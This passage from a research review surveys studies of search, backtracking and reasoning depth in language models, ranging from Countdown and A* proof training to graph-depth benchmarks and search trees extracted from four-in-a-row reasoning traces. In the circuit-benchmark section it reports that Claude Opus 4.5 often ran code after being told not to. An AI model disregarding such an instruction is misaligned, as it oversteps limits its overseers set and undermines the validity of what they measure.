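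The researchers then selected 10,000 problems that the search programs had failed to solve while generating the training data. The improved models solved about 36% of these. A harder set contained 10,000 problems that none of the twelve programs could solve. Xiang and colleagues read the results as showing that the original model solved about 1% of the harder set and the models with further training solved up to 4%.

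The increase is real, but the programs were a weak baseline. Four numbers allow 24 possible first steps (six pairs and four operations), then 12, then 4, for at most 1,152 complete branches. A program that tried them all would solve every problem in either set almost instantly. The twelve programs failed because their rules of thumb discarded the right branch. The models therefore learned to search branches that the programs skipped, which is useful but doesn't require a new method of reasoning.

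Xiang and colleagues hoped that their approach, Meta Chain-of-Thought, would let a model improve the search procedure itself and so solve kinds of problem that hand-written search could not. In Countdown, however, their model succeeded only about as often as the search programs after further training. Lehnert and colleagues' further training shortened the written searches but did not raise the success rate. Partly because of these results, Xiang and colleagues called the evidence for new reasoning methods weak, though they left open whether longer training would change this. Evidence from large models trained by reinforcement learning should be considered separately, because those models start with far more knowledge.

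### Keeping track of the tree

A written trace turns a branching tree into a single sequence of text. When a language model backtracks, it often doesn't identify the earlier step to which it is returning, so it has to work this out again from the text each time. The trace can instead be written as an explicit linearised tree, in which every step includes a pointer to the step it continues from. Adding these pointers improves task performance and search efficiency compared with both reasoning models that leave the tree implicit and separate search programs guided by a language model's estimates. Part of the weakness of ordinary written search may therefore come from poor record-keeping rather than poor choices. The result also supports the use of labelled steps in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's Diligent Learner.

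*TSLM* (tree-structured language modelling), a 2026 paper, extends this idea by training models on complete search trees, including the failed attempts. The models use special tokens to mark where branches divide, which lets them extend several branches without reprocessing the text those branches share. One version of the abstract reports 100% accuracy on the Game of 24, against 17% for a model that writes a single sequence. The abstract on the ICLR conference website gives no figures and mentions only robust performance, so the exact numbers may not be reliable.

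In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) taught pretrained language models of one to three billion parameters to write logical proofs. The model receives facts and rules in ordinary language and must prove a given statement. It gets credit only if every step is valid.

The training examples came from A*, a classic search algorithm. A* keeps a list of statements it could process next and always chooses the one with the lowest value of

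f = w + h,

where w is the cost of reaching the statement so far and h estimates the cost still to come. In this case, cost means the depth of the proof. If h never overestimates, A* finds the shallowest proof. Suppose the known facts are that Terah was the father of Abraham, Abraham of Isaac and Ishmael, and Isaac of Jacob, and the task is to prove that Terah was an ancestor of Jacob. With h set to zero, the search also works out who Ishmael's ancestors were. With a good estimate, it ignores Ishmael and builds the line back from Jacob.

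Opedal and colleagues first applied SFT to written records of these searches, in which each step names the facts and the rule it uses. They then used reinforcement learning, in some versions with rewards based on A*. The accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model on ProofWriter, a collection of logic problems, rose from about 0% to as much as 93.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger general-purpose model, reached 79.6% with examples in the prompt. Only the small model was trained specifically for this task, so the comparison shows how much that training helped on the task, not that the small model reasons better overall.

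Rewarding correctness alone gave the highest accuracy, while rewards based on A* produced shorter searches but somewhat lower accuracy. On a second dataset with a larger search space, models trained on searches guided by an imperfect estimate h became more accurate than those trained on searches guided by a perfect one, possibly because a perfectly guided search makes few detours, so its record resembles a clean solution and models learn less from it.

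These proofs don't need the kind of backtracking at issue in the dispute, because every statement that follows from the facts and rules stays true. An irrelevant step wastes effort but never has to be undone. If the model needlessly works out Ishmael's ancestors, it can carry on from the other facts.

### Backtracking without writing

In the graph experiments, a fixed number of layers limited how far the network could search before answering. Some newer models avoid this limit by passing their internal state through the same layers many times. Cui and Ye (2026) studied one such looped model, Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*. Unlike the models above, Huginn was not trained on search traces.

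Huginn learned to produce output after varying numbers of loops, so a researcher can stop it after any loop and read the answer it would give. Cui and Ye read its answers after each of 30 loops on 260 four-option multiple-choice questions. For example, when they asked how scientists classify starfish, the model began with similar probabilities for all the options, then favoured "fish", and finally settled on the correct answer, "echinoderm".

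Cui and Ye count a case as backtracking if one answer leads for at least three loops in a row, then another leads for at least three and becomes the final answer. The model backtracked in 32% of cases, and its accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. In 72% of the backtracking cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The model spent 54% more loops exploring when the wrong options were plausible than when Cui and Ye replaced them with obviously unrelated ones.

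These figures show that the model changes its preferred answer in a systematic way, but they are weaker evidence of search. Only 52% of the changes ended on the correct answer, so almost half replaced one wrong answer with another. The higher accuracy is also a correlation, since the questions on which the model changes its answer may differ from the others. Most importantly, the model is choosing among four given answers. Moving from "fish" to "echinoderm" revises one choice, but it doesn't show that the model built a chain of steps on the first answer, found that the chain failed and returned to the point where it went wrong.

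Cui and Ye compared no other model, and say it is unknown whether larger models or open-ended questions would show the same pattern.

### Beyond the trained depth

A model that has learned a search procedure should be able to use it on deeper problems than those in its training data. Saparov and colleagues tested this by training a network only on graphs with lookaheads of up to 12. It could also solve graphs with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but nothing larger. The same architecture had solved graphs with lookaheads of 20 when its training included them, so the network had the capacity for a deeper search but didn't learn one from the smaller lookaheads.

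Their analysis of the network suggests why. To reach as far as possible, each layer would have to combine the longest paths found so far. The network often combined shorter ones because that was enough for every graph in its training data. Training did not reward it for learning the general version of the procedure.

The question can't be answered with the version of Countdown that Gandhi and colleagues used. Their tests had new numbers and new targets, but every problem had four starting numbers and so a maximum depth of three. A fifth number makes the tree only one step deeper, but the search traces can then run to 60,000 tokens, about fifteen times what the model could read at once.

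*TSLM* has the most encouraging result. One version of its abstract reports that the model extrapolated from training to 20-by-20 grids with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for Tree of Thoughts. If that holds up, a model that represents branches explicitly can apply a search procedure to problems well beyond its training examples. Opedal and colleagues' headline figures give one accuracy for each dataset, combining shallow and deep proofs. Cui and Ye don't vary the depth of their questions in a controlled way, and running their model for more loops gives it more time without making the problem deeper.

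### Why toy tasks are easier than science

In all of these tasks, it is easy to tell when a branch has failed. In Countdown, for example, a branch that ends at 13 has failed if the target is 10. The tasks also supply the possible moves. Saparov and colleagues, for instance, list every link in the graph in the prompt. Like board games, these tasks lack the slow, ambiguous feedback and open-ended choice of ideas found in research. Success in them is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can propose good hypotheses or judge a doubtful branch.

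These networks' failures also aren't direct evidence that large language models would fail. Most of the networks were trained from random weights on one kind of puzzle. A large language model is trained on text about many kinds of problem and may have other ways of solving them.

Generating the training data is another obstacle. A short program can write half a million Countdown traces because it can already search for the puzzle's solutions. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that such programs don't exist for every problem. Xiang and colleagues tried to produce a realistic trace by running Monte Carlo tree search with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on a single mathematics problem. They judged each partial solution by having the model complete it 128 times and checking the results against the known answer. One tree took up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100. The trace backtracked excessively,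 sometimes abandoning steps from which every completion had been correct. A simpler search that always extended the most promising step gave a cleaner trace, but it still needed the answer in advance, which a researcher working on an open problem doesn't have.

Xiang and colleagues also tried a simple form of search training on a general language model with eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on sequences of wrong solutions to mathematics problems followed by a correct one, so that it could make up to eight attempts within its output. The model learned to make more attempts on harder problems, averaging 2.45 on the easiest level and 5.84 on the hardest. Its accuracy improved by only 2%. The researchers attribute the small gain to a shortage of training data and to a mismatch between the new examples and the model's earlier reinforcement learning.

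## Tests that vary how deep a problem is

Large language models contain far more knowledge than the small networks in those experiments, so researchers test them separately. They usually give a model the same kind of problem at many depths and see where its accuracy falls. Accuracy may fall because the search is harder or because the model has to keep track of a long text, and the best-known of these tests did not separate the two causes.

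### A long procedure and a deep choice

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed. A larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so four disks take 15. A simple rule determines every move in that solution, so the player never has to choose. On odd-numbered moves, the smallest disk goes to the next peg in a fixed cycle. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

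A maze with one fork and two ten-room corridors, only one of which leads out, can be solved in ten moves. But a player who picks the wrong corridor finds out ten moves later and then has to go back to the fork. Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, which requires only a long procedure, this maze requires a small but deep search.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero once the puzzle passed a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less, although they had not reached their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how far such models can reason.

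Part of the collapse came from how the models were tested. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) points out that a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river has no solution for six or more pairs with the boat provided, so models scored zero on those versions. Errors also compound over an answer of thousands of tokens. When Lawsen asked for a short program instead of a list of moves, several models solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. But he ran too few trials for reliable statistics, and programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks.

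Limits on output length explain less of the failure. Lawsen himself estimates that the models had room to write out solutions for 12 or 13 disks, but most failed before nine. He suggests that the models shortened their answers before reaching the limit, and some outputs included a note about this. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeats the puzzle with up to eight disks and 30,000 tokens, and concludes that the token limit was not the main cause of failure.

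The Tower of Hanoi results are poor evidence about search, whatever caused the models to fail. Accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks even when Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the solution algorithm. The number of moves is also a poor guide to difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Lawsen argues that the number of options at each move matters more than the number of moves, while Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few river puzzles of that size in training. These models all date from early 2025, so the sizes at which they failed are now mainly of historical interest.

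### The Deep Reasoning Dataset

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a test in which the solver has a real choice to make. Each problem in their Deep Reasoning Dataset is a list of one-way links in random order, and the model has to write out a path from a start to a goal. Abulhair Saparov, who led the graph experiments with small transformers, is a co-author.

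A problem's difficulty depends on two numbers. The number of branches, B, is how many links leave the start. The lookahead, L, is a measure from Saparov's earlier experiments of how many steps ahead a solver has to look before it knows which link to take. In the proof that Alice can shiver, B and L are both 2. On a single chain of any length, L is always 1 because the solver never has to choose between links.

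Earlier graph tests were shallow by this measure. On the hard problems of NLGraph, an older benchmark, o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 96%, but the average lookahead there is below two. The new dataset has lookaheads from 2 to 800 and up to 16 branches. Rameshkumar and colleagues tested those two reasoning models, two ordinary language models (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o) and, on a few problems, the full version of o3.

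Every model's accuracy fell abruptly as the lookahead grew. The reasoning models stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than the ordinary ones, but their accuracy dropped at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, and sooner with more branches. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, o3 solved 10% of problems with two branches and none with more. The researchers then rewrote the graphs as invented facts in English, such as "Everyone that is rowzo is hatho", and asked only for the next step of a proof. Accuracy now collapsed at a lookahead of about 16 to 32, settling near one half with two branches and near one quarter with four, as expected from guessing.

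The reasoning models rarely reached their token limits and wrote less on the hardest problems, so token limits were not the cause. R1's written reasoning suggests that its errors began as failures to find an item in a long list. The researchers read 20 cases in which R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15 it had overlooked a link that had already appeared in the text, and in 5 it had missed one of the branches at the start. It then explored the wrong branch correctly, reached the end and gave up. These are also partly failures to backtrack, because a model that re-read the list before giving up might have recovered.

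A control experiment with single chains, where no search is necessary, supports this reading. The models did much better than with two branches, but accuracy still fell as the chains got longer. When the links appeared in the order of the path, all the models were nearly perfect. Raising the lookahead in this dataset also lengthens the list, because every wrong branch has to be about as long as the right one. A problem with 16 branches and a lookahead of 100 has more than 1,600 points. Some of the decline that looks like an effect of depth must therefore come from prompt length.

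Rameshkumar and colleagues also measured how deep real problems are. In a large graph of facts from Wikidata, and in a collection of scientific and other networks, 99% of random pairs of points need a lookahead of 100 or less, so the models could handle most of them. The proofs in NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, are harder. Their median length is about 16 lines, and a quarter are longer than about 32 lines, the length at which the models' proof planning broke down.

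The comparison with proofs is loose, because the number of lines measures the length of the printed solution, not the search needed to find it. Random pairs of points in a network of facts are even less like research questions. But the measurements do show that a model can score high on typical problems and still fail completely on the rare deep ones.

### Measuring γ at each depth

The proof that a Diligent Learner succeeds assumes that γ, the chance that the next proposed step is good, stays above some fixed value at every depth. *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to measure γ.

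The model has to reconstruct a hidden formula that turns a row of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. The formula is a sum of terms, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 (mathematicians call it GF(2)):

f = a₁M₁ + a₂M₂ + … + aₙMₙ.

Each a is a bit that switches its term on or off. Each M is the product of three bits chosen from twelve others, v₁ to v₁₂. At depth g, the model gets the first g terms and 32 new examples with their results. In every example, the next term is on and all later terms are off. The model must name the three bits in the next term.

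A smaller version shows how this works. Suppose there are only five v bits, each term uses two of them, and the model already knows that the first term is a₁v₁v₂. It sees three examples:

| a₁ | v₁ to v₅ | Result | Known term | Next term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model has to work out the last two columns itself. The next term is 1 in every row, so both of its bits must be 1 in every row. Only v₃ and v₅ meet that condition. A solver who ignored the known term would read the 0 in the first row as the next term's value and rule out the correct answer. In the full benchmark, once a row has two known terms switched on, a solver who ignores them does less than half a percentage point better than a coin toss. The earlier terms alone don't help predict the next one either, because the generator picks each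 term at random.

Only one of the 220 possible sets of three bits is correct, so a program can check the answer by comparing it with the hidden set. The share of exact matches at depth g estimates γ at that depth. The model always receives correct earlier terms and never has to backtrack, so Koplow and colleagues treat the estimate as an upper limit.

| Models | Depths | Without tools | With tools |
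|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters | 1 to 31 | Falls with depth; near chance at 31 | Errors no longer grow with depth |
| GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 31 to 127 | Well above the small models at 31, then substantially lower | Close to 1, even at 127 |

"Tools" here means that the model can write and run a program. The best small model, a 30-billion-parameter version trained for reasoning, did well at shallow depths, but its performance fell sharply at around 15 known terms. The larger models were tested on only 60 questions each, about ten per depth and condition. Even ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true γ of 0.75. Claude Opus 4.5 also seemed to do well without tools, but it often ran code after being told not to.

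A later version of the paper, retitled *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, adds results for the small models with tools. It estimates how many of the known terms each model was in effect using. The number of unused terms generally grew with depth when models had no tools, but with tools they used nearly all the terms at every depth. The smallest models needed several rounds of running and correcting their programs, which raised their token use by up to about 35%.

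### What this implies for a constant γ

On this task, we can't assume that γ stays constant and usefully large for small models without tools, because their good steps become hardly more common than lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random would still have a γ of at least 1 in 220. At that minimum, the lemma would allow about 1,520 attempts per step for a 50-step solution with the δ of 0.05 used earlier, and a simple program could try all 220 answers. An open research problem has no list of possible steps, so γ has no such minimum there.

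Once a solver has removed the known terms, the next one is as easy to identify at depth 127 as at depth 1, but the amount of arithmetic grows. At depth 127 the solver has to check 127 terms in each of 32 rows, which makes over 4,000 small calculations, and a program does them almost instantly. The results with tools therefore suggest that γ can stay high when each step requires more computation, but they don't show that it stays high when the next idea is harder to think of.

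Koplow and colleagues conclude that progress towards superintelligence depends less on deeper search than on models that can build and use tools. Their benchmark can't support the claim about search, because it always supplies the correct earlier steps, which removes the need to search.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses puzzles about rearranging a sequence to make a similar case for tools. GPT-4o solved 78% at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. If its chance of a mistake at each step were constant, it would have solved about 47% at depth 30 and 29% at depth 50. The steeper decline suggests that mistakes become more frequent as the text gets longer, which the paper attributes to the network's attention being spread over more text. GPT-4o's scores are out of date, but an ordinary breadth-first search solves these puzzles in under a tenth of a second, so no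 model needs to work through them in writing.

### When a longer chain stops helping

If mistakes build up along a chain of reasoning, there should be a length beyond which more steps do harm. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) derive such a length in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*. They treat a problem as a choice among N possible answers. They argue that, with a fixed amount of training data, the chance of error in choosing among m options grows as m^(2/d), where d is roughly the number of independent ways the inputs vary.

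A chain of thought replaces one large choice with several small ones. If n steps have equal numbers of options, each step has N^(1/n), and the total error is at most proportional to

n · N^(2/(dn)).

With a million possible answers and d = 4, this gives:

| Steps | Options per step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 63 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 6 | 10 | 19 |
| 12 | about 3 | 21 |
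| 20 | 2 | 28 |

The first few divisions help a lot. The best chain has about seven steps with about seven options each. Beyond that, adding steps makes each choice only slightly easier, which doesn't make up for the added chance of error. In general, the best number of options per step is e^(d/2) and the best number of steps is (2/d) ln N. If a task's steps already have fewer options than e^(d/2), making the chain longer only adds errors.

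Small transformers trained on artificial tasks behaved as the theory predicts. Nadgir and colleagues also prompted two pretrained language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3, to write shorter or longer chains on mathematics problems. Errors were usually lowest at an intermediate length. The hardest group of competition problems had no clear optimum, and the researchers had chosen the grouping that gave the clearest signal. They say these tests don't prove that an optimal length exists. Neither model is a recent reasoning model, and a longer text isn't necessarily a deeper chain.

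The theory also assumes that a wrong choice is final, so every added step adds to the total error. If a solver can recognise a mistake and go back, as the Diligent Learner does, extra steps mainly require extra attempts. The optimum therefore applies to chains without backtracking and doesn't limit how deep a search tree can usefully be. Nadgir and colleagues also assume that the model can already tell which next steps are plausible, which is often the hard part of a new scientific problem.

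### Newer models and open choices

Newer models still get worse as problems get deeper. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests eight models on logical deductions with two possible answers. Most declined sharply after depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed accurate until depth 12 but was close to chance by depth 22, and GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and then declined. The problems were far shorter than the models' context windows. Depth here counts something different from the lookaheads of 100 at which R1 failed on graphs, so the lower numbers don't mean the newer models are worse.

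Newer results supersede some of the older ones. On the circuit benchmark, small models were only guessing at depth 31, but larger models solved most problems at that depth, and with tools they were nearly perfect at four times the depth. The exact points of failure in the Deep Reasoning Dataset were measured on models from the first half of 2025. Newer models still do worse as problems get deeper, at least on the Prolog problems.

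None of these tests requires a model to find good candidate moves by itself, but life-and-death problems in the board game Go can. In these problems, the player must find a move that saves or captures a group of stones however the opponent replies. *TsuGO* (2026) reports results with and without a list of four candidate moves. On the easy problems, the open model Kimi-K2.5 scored 52.0 with the list and 27.8 without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.0 on easy problems with the list and 19.0 on hard problems without it, but this comparison is less informative because the difficulty changed too. Tests that supply the options therefore probably overestimate how well a model would search in research.

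A problem that requires deep search from one solver may not require it from another. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), image and video generators choose chess moves without running a search. The researchers sorted chess puzzles by how deep Stockfish had to search before it preferred the right move. The generators did worse on puzzles that needed more than one level of search, but their accuracy did not keep falling between depth 2 and depth 30. On 699 puzzles that Stockfish solved only by searching deep, the video model found the first move 52.6% of the time, about twice the rate of the simple rules used for comparison. Finding the first move is easier than working out the whole line, but the model's accuracy still depended much less on depth than one would expect if it had to search as Stockfish does.

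## Search trees recovered from language models' written reasoning

Tests at different depths show where a model's accuracy falls, but they show little about how the model searched before it failed. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and this text often includes the options they consider, the consequences they predict and the points where they give up. Researchers have started to convert this text into search trees and measure the trees' depth and breadth.

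In the most detailed work of this kind, *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues used the game four-in-a-row because it already has a tested model of human play. It is also probably much rarer than chess in training data, so language models are less likely to play it from memory. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that people plan more deeply in this game as they gain experience.

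### The tournament and the trees

Twenty-seven models played a tournament of 1,404 games, in which every pair met four times. (One model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two.) On each turn, a model received the rules and the current board as text, wrote its reasoning and named a square. The companies behind closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 release only summaries of the models' reasoning, so Chen and colleagues analysed the 14 models whose complete traces they could read, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Those models produced 9,696 traces in 1,092 games.

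GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree. For example, if a trace lists squares P and Q as possible moves, and R and S as the opponent's possible replies to P, the tree has P and Q at depth 1, and R and S below P at depth 2. GPT-5 had to include every move considered in the trace and add none of its own. On 140 traces that a person had also transcribed, GPT-5's tree had the same maximum depth as the person's tree 98.6% of the time and matched it exactly 75% of the time. Most of the mismatched trees differed by about one move, and GPT-5 did not systematically miss deeper moves.

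The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies, where a ply is one move by either player. The average ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models. The estimate for people is four to six plies. In the traces that a person transcribed, about 70% of the moves were candidates for the model's own next move.

Models that wrote larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also wrote larger trees and won more often at high effort than at medium. Both settings use the same network, so the extra reasoning must have helped. But higher effort can lengthen every part of the reasoning, including the part where the model works out what is on the board, so the larger trees may not account for all of the improvement.

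To separate the effects of breadth and depth, Chen and colleagues used both to predict each model's win rate. Breadth, the number of first moves considered, had a coefficient of 0.075 (p = 0.0025), while depth had a coefficient of −0.015 (p = 0.82). Among models that considered the same number of first moves, those that looked further ahead did not win more. But the analysis included only 14 models, and depth and breadth rose together, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth.

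### Choosing a move with or without the look-ahead

A model might write out a long line of play and then ignore it when choosing a move. Testing for this requires a rule for how look-ahead should affect the choice. The standard rule in two-player games is minimax backup, which works back from the ends of the tree and gives each position the lowest value among the possible next positions if the opponent is to move, or the highest if the player is.

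Suppose a player is choosing between moves A and B. Right after the move, A looks worth 5 and B looks worth 2. After the opponent's best reply, A's value falls to −3 and B's falls to 1. A myopic player compares 5 with 2 and picks A, while a player who uses the deeper nodes compares −3 with 1 and picks B.

Chen and colleagues compared four decision models, each of which tries to predict a language model's moves. All four score positions in the way van Opheusden and colleagues' model does, with weights fitted separately to each language model. They differ in how they use the tree:

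- The no-tree model ignores the trace and scores every legal move.
- The myopic model scores only the first moves that the trace considers, each in the position immediately after it.
- The full-tree model applies minimax backup to the whole written tree.
- The discount model gives each position a mixture of its immediate score and the value of what follows.

The discount model's formula is

V(s) = (1 − λ)h(s) + λV′(s),

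where h(s) is the immediate score of position s, and V′(s) is the highest or lowest value among the next positions in the tree, depending on whose turn it is. If the tree stops at s, V(s) is just h(s). Setting λ to 0 gives the myopic model and setting it to 1 gives the full-tree model. In the example, A is worth 5 − 8λ and B is worth 2 − λ, so the player prefers B only if λ is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

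Thirteen of the language models had enough usable moves for this comparison, and the myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model for all of them. On turns where exactly one of the two was right, the myopic model was right 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. The best-fitting λ was close to zero for all thirteen. By contrast, Van Opheusden and colleagues found that people's moves were harder to predict without a tree search.

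The traces were still informative, because the myopic model did better than the no-tree model. The improvement was greatest for language models that considered few first moves. Those models' decisions depended largely on which moves they considered.

The scoring features came from research on people and might suit shallow judgements better than deep ones, so Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with generic features, which count how many pieces each side has in every possible line of four. The myopic model still fitted better for all thirteen language models. This time λ was zero for ten of them, but 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B on high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B on medium effort. At 0.44, a player would narrowly prefer B in the example. The claim that language models entirely ignore their deeper look-ahead is therefore too strong for these three.

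The full-tree model may also poorly describe how a language model would use look-ahead. When a trace explores replies to one candidate but not another, the full-tree model compares a position after the opponent's reply with one before it. A language model might use look-ahead more loosely, for example only to reject moves that lose immediately. In tests on simulated moves, Chen and colleagues' method could tell a myopic player from a full-tree player in 12 of 13 cases, but these tests didn't cover players who follow some other rule.

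A myopic player can still take account of what the opponent will do, because the features include the opponent's unfinished lines. A line of three with an open end means the opponent can win next turn, and the language models that gave more weight to such threats won more games. A player who has learned to recognise a threat doesn't need to imagine the move that carries it out, so part of what looks like short-sightedness may be learned judgement replacing a one-step search.

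### Deleting parts of the reasoning

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning affects the move at all. For three of the language models, another model labelled each paragraph of a trace with the first move it belonged to and the depth of the moves it discussed. The researchers deleted some paragraphs, gave the language model its own edited reasoning and made it name a move straight away. They then counted how often the move changed. The figures for the three models are in the same order throughout:

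| Text missing from the trace | Move changed | Same edit to the largest rejected branch |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and whole branch for the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| As above, but with paragraphs on first moves restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| As above, but with paragraphs on replies restored too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting only the final decision changed the move at most 2.1% of the time. Deleting the chosen branch as well had a large effect, so the written reasoning did influence the move. Restoring the paragraphs that discuss only first moves removed almost all of that effect, which means the deeper paragraphs added little. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallowest evaluation of each move drives the choice.

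The experiment doesn't show that looking further ahead was useless, because a paragraph about a first move may contain a verdict that the model reached that way. If a model works through three replies and then writes that its move is safe, the verdict mentions only the first move, so the experiment restores the verdict without the replies. Restoring these paragraphs also puts the move's name back into the text, and a model that has to answer at once may favour a move it has just read about.

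A stronger test would stop the model before it reaches a verdict, change a deep part of the line so that the opponent's reply wins, and then let the model continue reasoning. If it still chose the losing move, that would be much stronger evidence that it doesn't use deep look-ahead. The comparison of decision models avoids the problem with verdicts because it uses the unedited traces, and it supports the same conclusion. Together, the two results make it likely that these models mostly chose moves by shallow evaluation in this game.

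### How far the result extends

The gap between the language models' 1.78 plies and people's four to six is probably the least reliable part of the comparison. The human figure is an estimate from the moves players made, while Chen and colleagues counted the moves that language models wrote down. A written trace is closer to players' own reports of their planning, which also gave lower depths. A fairer comparison would use transcripts of people thinking aloud, or infer the language models' depth from the moves they played.

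The language models also had no practice, since each turn began with the rules and the current board, and nothing carried over from earlier games. The models chose moves by shallow evaluation, much like the first-time players that Collins and colleagues studied, although they wrote down deeper lines that those players might never have considered. The study tested how these models play an unfamiliar game by default, so it doesn't show how they would play after training on it.

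The study also covers only one game, and its 14 models don't include even the leading closed systems of 2025. Players of four-in-a-row can often do well by blocking obvious threats, so the game may reward breadth and quick judgement more than a long proof would.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may be myopic because it cannot carry values back through a tree scattered over a long text, or because it has learned to respond to obvious threats instead of calculating. They also suggest that myopia may be sensible, because a language model makes mistakes when it keeps track of an imagined board. If each imagined move has a 15% chance of introducing an error, the model's picture of the board four plies ahead is right only about half the time, so the model should give that position less weight.

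The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the model's imagined boards are unreliable, a program that tracks the position might be enough to make deeper search worthwhile, much as tools helped models on the circuit benchmark. If the model fails to use what it writes, it may need a different kind of training. Chen and colleagues favour explicitly rewarding the use of deep look-ahead, since a reward for the outcome alone doesn't require a model to act on its own analysis. They did not test either remedy.

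### Trees in mathematics and science

Most mathematics problems have one right answer, so researchers can study which kinds of tree lead to it. In *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model summarise each solution as a numbered list of steps. They split the full text at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", and the model matched each piece to one or more steps. When a piece matched an earlier step than the piece before it, they started a new branch from that point.

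Researchers collected equal numbers of right and wrong answers from five reasoning models on tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge, then trained a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier was right about 69% of the time on average when given only the length of the reasoning, and about 75% when given the search tree recovered from it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The tree helped most on a broad test of knowledge and hardly at all on programming.

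More search was not always better, since both too much and too little branching were common in the wrong answers that Jiang and colleagues examined. Models sometimes produced a well-organised tree but answered wrongly because they had misread the problem or made an arithmetic mistake. They also sometimes produced a messy tree and reached the right answer by guessing or trying every possibility. The shape of the tree also varied with the subject. On hard mathematics, the model they examined most closely reached later steps through repeated backtracking. On graduate-level science questions, it kept returning to the same difficult concepts.

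Depth in these trees is a position in a summary of the solution, so it differs from depth in plies. Checking an earlier step also counts as a new branch, so a wide tree may contain many ideas or one idea that the model checked many times. A narrow tree may reflect good judgement about what to try, or steps that the model took without writing them down. For such trees on competition mathematics, *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a median width of 5 and depth of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, 12 and 11 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 and 12 for Claude Opus 4.8, and 28.5 and 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.

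A simpler measure is the share of steps in abandoned branches. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), which covers ten reasoning models on mathematics and science, a lower share predicted correct answers better than the length of the reasoning or the amount of checking did. Accuracy also rose significantly when the researchers edited the abandoned branches out of the traces. This suggests that an abandoned branch can worsen the reasoning that follows it, and that the correlation doesn't arise only because hard problems cause both abandoned branches and wrong answers.

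That result supports the Diligent Learner's design of dropping a failed branch from its context after backtracking. It is also consistent with Gandhi and colleagues' finding that models learn more from traces that include mistakes. A model may need to see failures in training to learn how to recover from them, but still reason better when its own failures are removed from its context.

The value of exploring also depends on the problem. In *ReJump*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared traces from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with traces from the Game of 24. They recorded each attempted solution as a leaf of a tree and measured the distance between successive attempts, which is small if the attempts share most of their steps and large if the model went back near the beginning. On the Game of 24, greater distance between attempts was among the best predictors of success.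 On MATH-500, by far the best predictor was the share of attempts that were correct, although that is nearly the same as whether the model got the answer right.

DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini reached about the same accuracy in different ways. DeepSeek-R1 tried more solutions, which differed more from one another, while Grok 3 Mini tried fewer and got a higher proportion of them right. Zeng and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families on the Game of 24. Each attempt was about as likely to succeed in both groups, but the reasoning models solved more games because they made more attempts and varied them more.

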